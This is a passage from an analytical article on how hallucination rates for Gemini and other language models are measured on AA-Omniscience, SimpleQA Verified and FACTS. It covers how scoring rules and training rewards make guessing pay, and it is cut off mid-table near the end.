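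The format prevents any conclusion about tone, because a one-word answer contains no claim to be certain. TechRadar wrote that Gemini 3 Flash would "bluff", and Mowshowitz that Gemini 3 "would rather make something up". The test shows that Gemini answered when it would have done better to decline, but not that it would have presented the same answers confidently in a longer reply or that it had any sense that they were wrong.

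### Wrong reference answers

Some of the reference answers were probably wrong. A language model wrote them, and when Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026, it corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The *Methodology* does not say how many there were. A wrong reference answer causes a correct reply to be marked wrong but does not affect a model that declines the question, so these errors make models that answer everything look worse.

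Errors in the reference answers would have to be very common to change this conclusion. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53 correctly and 41 wrongly, and it gave partly correct answers to the other 6 or declined them. Suppose that 10 of the 100 reference answers were wrong and that Gemini 3 Pro gave the true answer to those 10 questions. Counting those replies as correct instead of wrong would lower its hallucination rate from 88% to about 84%, and the model would still rarely have declined to answer.

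The same correction would change accuracy much more, raising it from 53% to 63%. Faulty questions affect the hallucination rate less because removing them lowers both the number of wrong answers and the number of questions the model did not get right.

### From 88% to 91%

By March 2026, the published hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro had risen to 90.9%. The table compares the late-2025 rates with those in Artificial Analysis's March list. Artificial Analysis published the index of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the other index values are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate.

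| Model | Rate, late 2025 | Rate, March 2026 | Accuracy, March 2026 | Index, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 88% | 90.9% | 55.9% | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 92.2% | 54.0% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 87.4% | 39.0% | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September) | 88% | 89.5% | 28.9% | −35 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 81% | 82.1% | 40.7% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 51% | 51.3% | 37.6% | 6 |
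| Grok 4 | 64% | 64.2% | 41.4% | 4 |

Claude 4.1 Opus is missing because the March page lists its hallucination rate as 0%, which is almost certainly a display error. The page has no accuracy figure for the model, and the paper reported a hallucination rate far above zero.

Gemini 3 Pro's rate seems to have risen in late February or early March. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that its rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 50% in the March list, so the comparison must still have used 88% for Gemini 3 Pro.

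Artificial Analysis has not explained the change. The most likely cause is a new grader. Between January and June 2026, it replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google was withdrawing, with Gemini 3 Flash. A fresh run with the old grader would probably move the index by about half a point, but Gemini 3 Pro's index rose by three. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also gained about two points of accuracy, as expected if the new grader marked slightly more answers correct for every model.

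That may be only part of the explanation. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro in December but two points less accurate in March, so the change did not help all models equally. Artificial Analysis may also have corrected some reference answers or run Gemini 3 Pro again before Google shut it down on 9 March.

Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell slightly, from about 41% of all questions to 40%. The hallucination rate rose because more replies counted as correct, and many of these had previously been partly correct or declined. Those two categories together shrank from about 6% of all questions to 4%. They contain so few replies that moving about 100 of the 6,000 total is enough to shift the rate by a couple of points.

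On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader a second time, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and updated the results of all models. It chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgement. This change cannot have caused the rise to 91%, which was already listed five months earlier. After the change, a Google model no longer graded Google's models.

Artificial Analysis said the August change had a small effect, moving most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index. But the hallucination part of AA-Omniscience made up only 4% of that index at the time, so a model's hallucination rate could have moved by 20 points and changed its overall score by less than one. The SimpleQA Verified result is still better evidence that Gemini's rate did not depend on a Google grader. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a new set of questions, and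 it does not consider the new scores comparable with the old ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had exactly the same hallucination rate in the earlier results, but in the March list Gemini 3 Pro's rate is 3.5 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro did not answer roughly 2,600 questions correctly, so chance alone could move its rate by about one point, and the gap is probably real given the March grades. But re-scoring Gemini 3 Pro changed its rate by about as much, so it would be rash to conclude that the newer model is more prone to guessing. The accuracy ranking of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash is also unreliable, since it reversed within three months.

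The large differences hold in both sets of figures. Gemini 3 Pro was at least 14 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it did not know an answer, it was no more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to say so, and far less likely than GPT-5.1, whose rate was 51% in both sets.

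## How accuracy can rise while the hallucination rate stays the same

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, while the hallucination rate is the share of its missed questions that it answers wrongly. Missed questions also include those it answers only partly correctly or declines to answer. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore answer many more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro and still have the same hallucination rate at launch, because it gave wrong answers to the same share of the questions it missed.

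### Fewer misses, so fewer wrong answers

In the same notation as before, the overall wrong share splits into two factors:

$$\frac{i}{N} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \times \frac{p+i+a}{N}$$

Here $i/(p+i+a)$ is the hallucination rate, and $(p+i+a)/N$ is the share of questions missed, which is 1 minus the accuracy. So:

overall wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Gemini 3 Pro missed 47% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 41% of all questions. Jackson and colleagues ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro third when they announced the test, behind Grok 4 and GPT-5 (both 39%) and ahead of or level with Claude 4.1 Opus (36%), so its accuracy at launch must have been between 36% and 39%. It therefore missed 61% to 64% of the questions and, at the same 88% rate, gave wrong answers to 54% to 56% of all questions.

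| Measure | 2.5 Pro, launch | 3 Pro, launch | 2.5 Pro, March 2026 | 3 Pro, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36–39% | 53% | 39.0% | 55.9% |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 88% | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Overall wrong share | 54–56% | 41% | 53% | 40% |
| Omniscience Index | −20 to −15 | 13 | −14 | 16 |

According to the launch figures, Gemini 3 Pro gave roughly 740 to 900 fewer wrong answers than its predecessor on a test of 6,000 questions. That is an improvement for users, but the hallucination rate does not reflect it. In the March figures, the rate rose by 3.5 points while the share of wrong answers fell by 13 points. If Gemini 3 Pro had kept its predecessor's rate of 87.4%, its share of wrong answers would have been 38.5% instead of 40%, so the higher rate added less than two points.

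The index rose for the same reason. It is accuracy minus the share of all questions answered wrongly. At a fixed hallucination rate of 88%, each extra point of accuracy also lowers the wrong share by 0.88 points, so the index rises by 1.88. A rise of 14 to 17 points in accuracy therefore raises the index by 26 to 32 points. (This calculation gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of about 12 instead of the published 13 because the inputs are rounded.) At that hallucination rate, a model needs an accuracy of about 47% to score above zero, which Gemini 3 Pro achieved and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

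Gemini 2.5 Pro could have given as few wrong answers as Gemini 3 without learning any new facts if its hallucination rate had fallen to between 65% and 68%, close to Grok 4's 64%. Unlike the two Gemini models, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy but different hallucination rates, so GPT-5 answered 49% of all questions wrongly and Grok 4 only 39%.

The hallucination rate also barely changed on FACTS Parametric. It was about 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94% for Gemini 3 Pro, if we count as wrong every answer that was neither correct nor declined.

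### What the 88% and the 91% were percentages of

Gemini 3 Flash's hallucination rate of 91%, which made headlines in December 2025, covers only the questions the model did not know the answer to. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained this and quoted Artificial Analysis's definition. Overall, the share of false answers was less than half as large. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro in the same results, so it missed at most 47% of the questions and answered at most 43% wrongly.

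Vice wrongly described Gemini 3 Flash as the most likely of all the tested models to make up facts. In the March 2026 results from Jackson and colleagues, 29 entries had a higher hallucination rate.

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, published by DeepLearning.AI for AI specialists, wrongly defined the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would mean that 142% of the model's answers were either correct or incorrect. Readers can check similar reports by adding the two rates. If the sum exceeds 100%, they cannot both be shares of the same total.

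The most relevant figure for a user is probably the share of answers that are wrong, not counting replies where the model declined to answer. For Gemini 3 Pro at launch, this was between 41% and 44%, depending on how many of its few remaining replies were partly correct rather than abstentions. Everyday questions are easier and would produce fewer wrong answers.

### The two rates cover different questions

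When a model learns a fact, the question about that fact is no longer counted in its hallucination rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 88% therefore covers some 3,700 or 3,800 missed questions, while Gemini 3 Pro's 88% covers about 2,800. The sets overlap, but the questions Gemini 3 Pro still missed were probably harder on average, since a model with a better memory is likely to learn the less obscure facts first.

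A model's hallucination rate can stay the same even if its tendency to guess changes, because the questions it doesn't know change as it learns. If models tend to decline more often when a fact is very obscure, the rate should fall as a model learns, even if its behaviour doesn't change, because the facts it still doesn't know are more obscure. A flat rate would then mean that Gemini 3 Pro had become slightly more likely to guess. If the remaining questions are instead mostly ones with a tempting wrong answer, the rate should rise under unchanged behaviour, and a flat rate could hide some improvement.

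Simple bounds show how large the effect could be. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 39 right, answered 54 wrongly, and declined or partly answered the other 7. Suppose also that Gemini 3 Pro gave the same replies, except that it had learned the answers to 14 more questions.

- If its predecessor had answered all 14 wrongly, 40 wrong answers would remain among 47 missed questions, a rate of about 85%.
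- If the 14 included all 7 that its predecessor had declined or partly answered, every remaining miss would be a wrong answer, and the rate would be 100%.
- If the 14 were a typical mixture, the rate would stay at about 88%.

So selection alone could have lowered the rate by only three or four points. It could have raised the rate by as many as 12, in which case the observed 88% would mean that Gemini 3 Pro had started to decline some questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had guessed at. But that would require the newly known answers to be for exactly the questions Gemini 2.5 Pro had declined, which seems unlikely for more than a few questions. The bounds also ignore any facts that Gemini 2.5 Pro got right and Gemini 3 Pro got wrong. Still, it is hard to construct a plausible case in which selection hides a large change in how often Gemini declined questions it could not answer.

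A better comparison would use only the questions that both models missed. Artificial Analysis could presumably make this comparison from its own records, but the rates it publishes are totals. It does warn about a related problem, that scores on its index can change because the questions changed. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models then scored lower. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the lower scores to the new dataset, not to any decline in the models.

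### In the Gemini 2.5 family, models that knew more declined less

The same calculation can be done for three models of one generation on Google's test SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues did not report hallucination rates, but their figures are enough to calculate them. Because the test has no "partly correct" grade, the hallucination rate is the attempt rate minus the accuracy, divided by 100% minus the accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that is (84.0 − 10.2) / 89.8, or about 82%.

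| Model | Accuracy | Declined | Overall wrong share | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 16.0% | 73.8% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 3.1% | 69.1% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 1.1% | 43.6% | 97.5% |

A model that recalls more facts will inevitably decline somewhat fewer questions, because there are fewer it can't answer. But the models also declined a smaller share of the questions they did not answer correctly, from 18% for Flash-Lite to 4% for Flash and 2.5% for Pro. Flash got 17.6 percentage points more of the questions right than Flash-Lite, but its share of wrong answers was only 4.7 points lower, because it also answered many questions of the kind that Flash-Lite declined. The questions that Pro missed were probably the most obscure, which should have led it to decline a larger share of them.

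Models that know more do not always guess more when they don't know the answer. In the same results, Claude Opus 4 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 and had a slightly lower hallucination rate, 20% against 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5 guessed far more than its smaller versions (89%, against 28% for GPT-5 Mini and 36% for GPT-5 Nano), but Mini knew more than Nano and guessed less. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger open-weight models recalled more facts on AA-Omniscience but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

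In the Gemini 2.5 family, Pro was again the most prone to guess on AA-Omniscience in March 2026, but Flash and Flash-Lite had changed places. With reasoning switched on, the original versions had hallucination rates of 87% for Pro, 75% for Flash-Lite and 71% for Flash.

The rates on the two tests are not directly comparable. The instructions for AA-Omniscience invite models to say they don't know, while Haas and colleagues describe no such instruction for SimpleQA Verified. The questions and grading also differ. SimpleQA Verified counts a reply as declined if it lists several possible answers without choosing one, so the 1.1% of questions Gemini 2.5 Pro declined includes any such replies.

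### Counting the right answers lost by declining

An unchanged hallucination rate shows that Gemini 3 Pro was about as likely as its predecessor to produce a falsehood when it lacked the right answer. It does not show that the two models were equally good at telling what they knew. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies to AI, separates knowledge-awareness from the answering threshold under the names sensitivity and criterion. (The paper also labels a plain lack of knowledge as a failure of sensitivity, which blurs the distinction, since a model can lack a fact and still detect that it lacks it.)

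For example, a hypothetical model gets 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 60% chance on each of another 30, and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 30. If it always answers, it can expect 38 + 18 + 3 = 59 right answers and 41 wrong ones. The table shows what happens if it declines to answer some of the questions.

| What the model declines | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
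|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | 41 | 100% | 18 |
| The 30 questions with a 10% chance | 56 | 14 | 32% | 42 |
| All 60 questions with a 10% or 60% chance | 38 | 2 | 3% | 36 |
| 30 questions at random | 41.3 | 28.7 | 49% | 12.6 |
| 30 of the 40 questions with a 95% chance | 30.5 | 39.5 | 57% | −9 |

The top three rows could all describe one model with excellent knowledge-awareness, able to sort the questions perfectly into the three bands. Only its threshold for answering changes, yet its hallucination rate falls from 100% to 3%. A model with a rate near 100%, like Gemini's, could therefore still have a good sense of which answers are doubtful and give them anyway.

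A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because declining to answer lowers the rate however badly the model chooses which questions to decline. A model that declines at random has no knowledge-awareness, but its rate falls from 100% to 49%. The model in the bottom row declines questions it would almost certainly have answered correctly, and its rate still falls to 57%. Each needless abstention adds a question to the rate's denominator and no wrong answer to its numerator.

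These models differ in how many right answers they give up. Declining the 10% band loses 3 right answers and avoids 27 wrong ones. Declining 30 questions at random loses about 18 right answers and avoids only about 12 wrong ones, the same proportions as in the whole test. To match the careful model's hallucination rate of 32%, the model that declines at random would have to decline about 47 questions, leaving it with 31 right answers instead of 56.

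A tester can measure this on a real model by running it twice, once requiring an answer to every question and once allowing it to decline. The tester can then check how many of the questions it declined were ones it answered correctly when required to. Another method tests how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) does this with meta-d′, a measure that is meant to be unaffected by a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

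Some evidence suggests that such measures predict how useful abstention will be. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), models whose confidence was more informative about whether their answers were correct gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about (rank correlation 0.80). Their accuracy after this selection still depended mainly on their accuracy across all the questions.

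The FACTS Parametric results for two OpenAI models are a rough real-world version of the table. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reported that GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and was right on 64.3% of those it attempted, while o3 declined 1.9% and was right on 58.2%. These rates imply that GPT-5 answered about 56% of all questions correctly and 31% wrongly, and o3 about 57% correctly and 41% wrongly. GPT-5 gave 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and only about 1 point fewer right ones. If o3 had declined as many questions as GPT-5, with the extra ones chosen at random, it would have lost between 6 and 7 points of right answers.

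If GPT-5 and o3 could have answered about the same number of questions correctly, this suggests that GPT-5 abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. If GPT-5 could have answered more than o3, it gave up more right answers than the comparison shows. Checking this would require a run in which GPT-5 had to answer every question.

Even a second run would have shown little about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, because they declined so few questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 11 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, so answering them could have added at most 11 right answers, whether it chose which ones to decline well or at random.

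## Why scoring and training favour a guess

On a test that counts only correct answers, a model never gains by declining a question, because a guess might be right and a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered almost every question, which is the best way to take such a test. Google has disclosed little about how it trained them, so it is harder to establish whether tests of this kind made them so ready to answer.

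### When a guess pays

Let $p$ be the chance that a model's answer is right, and suppose that declining scores zero. Under plain accuracy, answering earns $p$ points on average, so it scores better than declining whenever $p$ is above 0%, the answering threshold.

The F-score, or F1, is a little stricter. Its formula simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{N + m}$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers, $N$ the number of questions and $m$ the number attempted. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator. The fraction grows only if $2p > F_1$, so a guess pays when its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified, which puts its threshold at about 28%.

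The threshold falls with the score, so F1 encourages guessing most in the models that score lowest. Claude Opus 4 had an F1 of 28.3, so a guess with more than a 14% chance of being right would have been expected to raise its score. If it had answered the 645 questions it declined and got 20% of them right, its F1 would have risen to 32.1, but its wrong answers would have risen from 163 to 679. Scored like the Omniscience Index, it would have fallen from 3 to −36.

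The Omniscience Index adds a point for a right answer and subtracts a point for a wrong one, so a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average. That is positive only when $p$ is above 50%.

A tester who wants some other threshold $t$ can get it by subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, recommend this penalty. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech.) The average gain from a guess is then

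$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$.

| Score | A guess pays above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| F1, for Claude Opus 4 | 14% |
| F1, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% |
| Omniscience Index (penalty of 1) | 50% |
| Penalty of 3 | 75% |
| Penalty of 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues also want testers to state the threshold in the question, as some human exams do. Without it, a model that guesses often and one that guesses rarely may both be reasonable, and the score mostly reflects which one happened to match the tester's preference. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for a wrong answer, but its prompt gives no threshold, only the instruction that declining is better than being wrong.

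### How three scores judged the same change to Gemini 3 Pro

In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple way to reduce wrong answers on OpenAI's original SimpleQA. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise, the reply counted as an abstention.

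One of the four models was Gemini 3 Pro. The paper gives its accuracy and its score with a one-point penalty. The other rows can be calculated from those two figures, to within a point because of rounding.

| Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71% | 61% |
| Wrong | 28% | 9% |
| Declined | 1% | 30% |
| F1 | 71 | 72 |
| Percentage correct minus percentage wrong | 43 | 52 |

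The check removed about 19 wrong answers for every 10 right ones, so the answers it withheld would have been right about a third of the time. Accuracy has a threshold of zero, so it fell by 10 points. F1's threshold for this model was about 36%, close to a third, so F1 hardly moved. The score in the last row has a threshold of 50%, and it rose by 9 points. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would have rejected a change that removed two-thirds of the wrong answers.

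GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, with lower accuracy and a better score once wrong answers cost a point.

The experiment also tested whether models guess less when the prompt states a reward for declining. Kalai and colleagues added a line to each question offering half a mark for declining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty. Without the consistency check, GPT-5's penalised score rose from 5 to 18, Grok 4's from 2 to 22 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14. Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 43 to 46. It had fewer wrong answers to avoid than GPT-5 or Grok 4, but about as many as Claude Opus 4.5, which gained more. The team used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison between companies, so a gap of a few points may mean little. Still, Gemini 3 Pro seems to have responded weakly to an explicit incentive to decline.

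Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the instructions were equivalent to the higher penalties of 3 and 9 points. They would have done better by declining every question.

### Why pretraining produces false facts

Scoring can explain why a model guesses, but not where its false answers come from. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Some falsehoods come from errors in that text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the text were true.

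Their example is the birthday of Kalai, the first author. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but it can't infer a birthday that is missing from its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern. It has still learned that a phrase like "Adam Kalai was born on" continues with a date, so it puts some probability on many dates, nearly all of them wrong.

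The proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts statements into true and false. It counts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test set for this classifier is half true statements and half random errors. The result is

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the classifier is wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a form of miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in the text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities. So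 if a well-trained model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it must produce false ones at roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies them.

For facts with no pattern at all, the team derives a more concrete bound. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln n}{\sqrt{n}} - \delta$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, and $\text{sr}$ is the "singleton rate", the share of examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. In words, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that it saw exactly once.

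Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%. Each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, which lowers the bound on the error rate by about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the correction for sample size lowers it by another half point. A perfectly calibrated model must then be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples, the sample-size correction is about 12 points, and the minimum error rate falls below 8%.

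Singletons are used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They don't imply that models forget what they have seen only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample turn up only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

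The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, whereas many professional facts in AA-Omniscience follow at least a loose pattern. It also describes a model straight after pretraining, before the developer has turned it into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a finished model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. So the theorem explains why Gemini could produce false dates and names, but it doesn't predict that the finished model would give them 88% of the time.

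*Innovation* (2026) criticises an earlier version of this framework, by Kalai and Vempala, for treating a statement as true only if it appears in the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a correct one. The 2025 paper mostly avoids this problem by starting from separate sets of valid and false statements and assuming that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text also contains false statements, but these should raise the error rate, so a lower bound on that rate should still hold.

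### Why later training can preserve the guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further on conversations, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. This stage, called post-training, could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such answers. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank a fair answer containing a falsehood above an abstention. Developers compare versions of a model on such tests and keep the ones that score well, which favours versions that guess, even if nobody intended to build them.

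Right-or-wrong rewards can have the same effect during training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, and training makes replies that score above the average for that set more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a model gives ten replies to a hard question, of which one is right, seven are wrong and two decline to answer. The table shows the total reward for the right, wrong and declining replies after subtracting the average from each reply's reward.

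| Reward | Average | Push towards answering | Push towards declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right, 0 for anything else | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for declining | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.2 |

With the first reward, a single lucky answer makes answering more likely and declining less likely, even though seven of the eight attempts failed. Declining earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, and can never earn more. Repeated over many questions, this can teach a model to answer however unsure it is. The second reward has the opposite effect, making answering less likely and declining more likely. Its threshold is 50%, so it would have favoured neither if half of the eight attempts had been right.

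If all eight attempts in the example are wrong, the first reward gives every reply zero, so the model learns nothing from the questions it is least able to answer. The second reward would still train it to decline. But if the model never declines in its ten replies, neither reward can make declining more likely, because there is no such reply to reinforce. A model that declines about 1% of questions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, would rarely produce such a reply, so its developer would probably have to show it examples of declining first.

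Researchers have begun to train models with an explicit option to abstain or with rewards that take abstention into account, and *I-CALM* (2026) cites several such projects. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues did. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) raises a related worry about reward models, the systems that score replies during post-training. If these systems give higher scores to long and confident answers, they could reward made-up answers even when answers are not marked right or wrong.

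The evidence from real models is weaker than the argument. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. That fits the argument, but post-training changes many things, and calibration is not the same as willingness to decline. The *Nature* experiment changed the prompts and added a check, but it used commercial models that had already been trained. It shows that a developer who judged by accuracy would reject a useful change, but not that scoring by accuracy had shaped any of the four models.

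Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this solution. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers, so a model could learn to follow a stated confidence threshold on tests but keep guessing when no threshold is given. Their three categories of correct, wrong and declined also leave out hedged answers, such as "I would guess 1987", that many users would find more helpful than no answer.

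### What Google measured

The factuality scores that Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro reward guessing to different degrees, but none subtracts points for a wrong answer.

- On SimpleQA Verified, the research paper used F1 as its main score, and the launch figures for Gemini 3 Pro gave accuracy.
- On FACTS Parametric, the main score is accuracy. Google reports how often models declined, but separately.
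- On FACTS Search, where models can use a search engine, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8%, and its overall score on the FACTS tests was 68.8%.

Haas and colleagues at Google wrote that they kept hard questions in SimpleQA Verified so that developers would have room to "hill-climb", or improve their scores step by step. This makes it more plausible that scores of this kind influenced Gemini, though it does not show that Google chose between versions of the model by their accuracy on the test.

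Tuning for F1 alone would not have produced Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour. If the model had declined 200 questions on which its answers had a 10% chance of being right, it would have lost 20 right answers and avoided 180 wrong ones, raising its F1 from 55.6 to 59.6. A model tuned for F1 should decline quite often, if it can tell which answers are doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never declined, which looks much more like the behaviour that plain accuracy rewards.

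But the same incentives applied to every company. Anthropic's models were scored on the same public benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4 still declined to answer most questions in SimpleQA Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guessed far less than GPT-5. Scoring explains why a developer has to make an effort, and perhaps accept lower accuracy, to get a model that declines to answer instead of guessing, but not why Google's models guessed so much more than Anthropic's. Explaining that difference would require knowing how each company rewarded abstention in post-training, or comparing two versions of one Google model trained with different rewards.

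### What Google disclosed

Google's public documents do little to explain this. Mashable's *Google won't say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (May 2026) reported that the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash did not mention hallucinations, while OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for their models. The card for Gemini 3 Pro mentioned them once, as one of the "general limitations of foundation models". The areas of evaluation listed in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card include reasoning, coding, tool use and long documents, but not factual recall or abstention.

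A Google spokesperson told Mashable that "hallucination rates have steadily fallen as core model capabilities advance", and pointed to the company's FACTS tests. The quoted reply contained no rates and did not address whether Google trains its models to decline to answer. Google planned to publish more about its safety evaluations with the rest of the Gemini 3.5 series, which it expected to release in June.

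Whether the spokesperson was right depends on the definition. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the share of all AA-Omniscience questions answered wrongly fell, but the hallucination rate, as defined here, did not. The hallucination rate fell later, but still before Google replied, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, declined to answer far more often.

Mashable's article also overreached in places. It said that Gemini and Google's AI search might be accurate only 68.8% to 83.8% of the time, but those are scores on deliberately hard tests and do not measure how often ordinary searches return a false answer. The criticism of the model cards describes the situation in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several newer cards, including one from October for Gemini 4 Argon.

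### AA-Omniscience joins a popular ranking

Kalai and colleagues doubted that separate hallucination tests would change much, since developers care most about the main leaderboards. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers, to one of these leaderboards, its Intelligence Index. The same revision, version 4.0, removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". From June, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counted for 8% of the index and the non-hallucination rate for 4%. These weights rose to 10% and 5% in September.

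The Intelligence Index does not use the Omniscience Index, so the 50% threshold does not carry over. It adds two parts of accuracy to one part of non-hallucination. Let $q$ be the share of questions a model does not get right and $h$ its hallucination rate. Turning an abstention into a right answer raises accuracy, but it also shrinks the group of missed questions, so the wrong answers already in that group weigh more. Turning it into a wrong answer simply raises $h$. Balancing the two, a guess pays when

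$$p > \frac{1}{2q + 1 - h}$$

For a model with Gemini 3 Pro's launch figures ($q = 0.47$, $h = 0.88$), the threshold is about 94%. If the same model had a hallucination rate of 50%, the threshold would be about 69%. With the figures from March 2026 ($q = 0.441$, $h = 0.909$), the threshold passes 100%, so even replacing an abstention with a correct answer would slightly lower the combined score.

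This is a much stronger reason to decline to answer than any of Google's own scores gave, but it applies to a small part of the index. Cutting the hallucination rate from 88% to 50% without losing accuracy would add 1.9 points to the overall score at the current weights. Other parts, such as the exam questions of HLE-Diamond, give credit only for correct answers.

The new weighting cannot have influenced Gemini 3 Pro, which came out two months earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a few weeks after the change and had a lower rate, as one would expect if Google had responded to it. But the timing does not prove this, because Google may have been responding to the criticism of Gemini 3 Pro in November, or already working on the problem. Not every developer responded to the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, three months after the revision, with an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination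 rate of nearly 90%, according to the website Live in the Future.

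## Whether Gemini could tell what it did not know

When Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro answered a question wrongly, it may have had no usable signal that the answer was doubtful, or it may have had one and answered anyway. Both problems produce the same hallucination rate but need different fixes. If the model has a signal but doesn't use it, Google only has to change when the model declines to answer. If it has no signal, declining more often will remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion until the model learns to recognise its errors.

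### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Missing signal | Unused signal |
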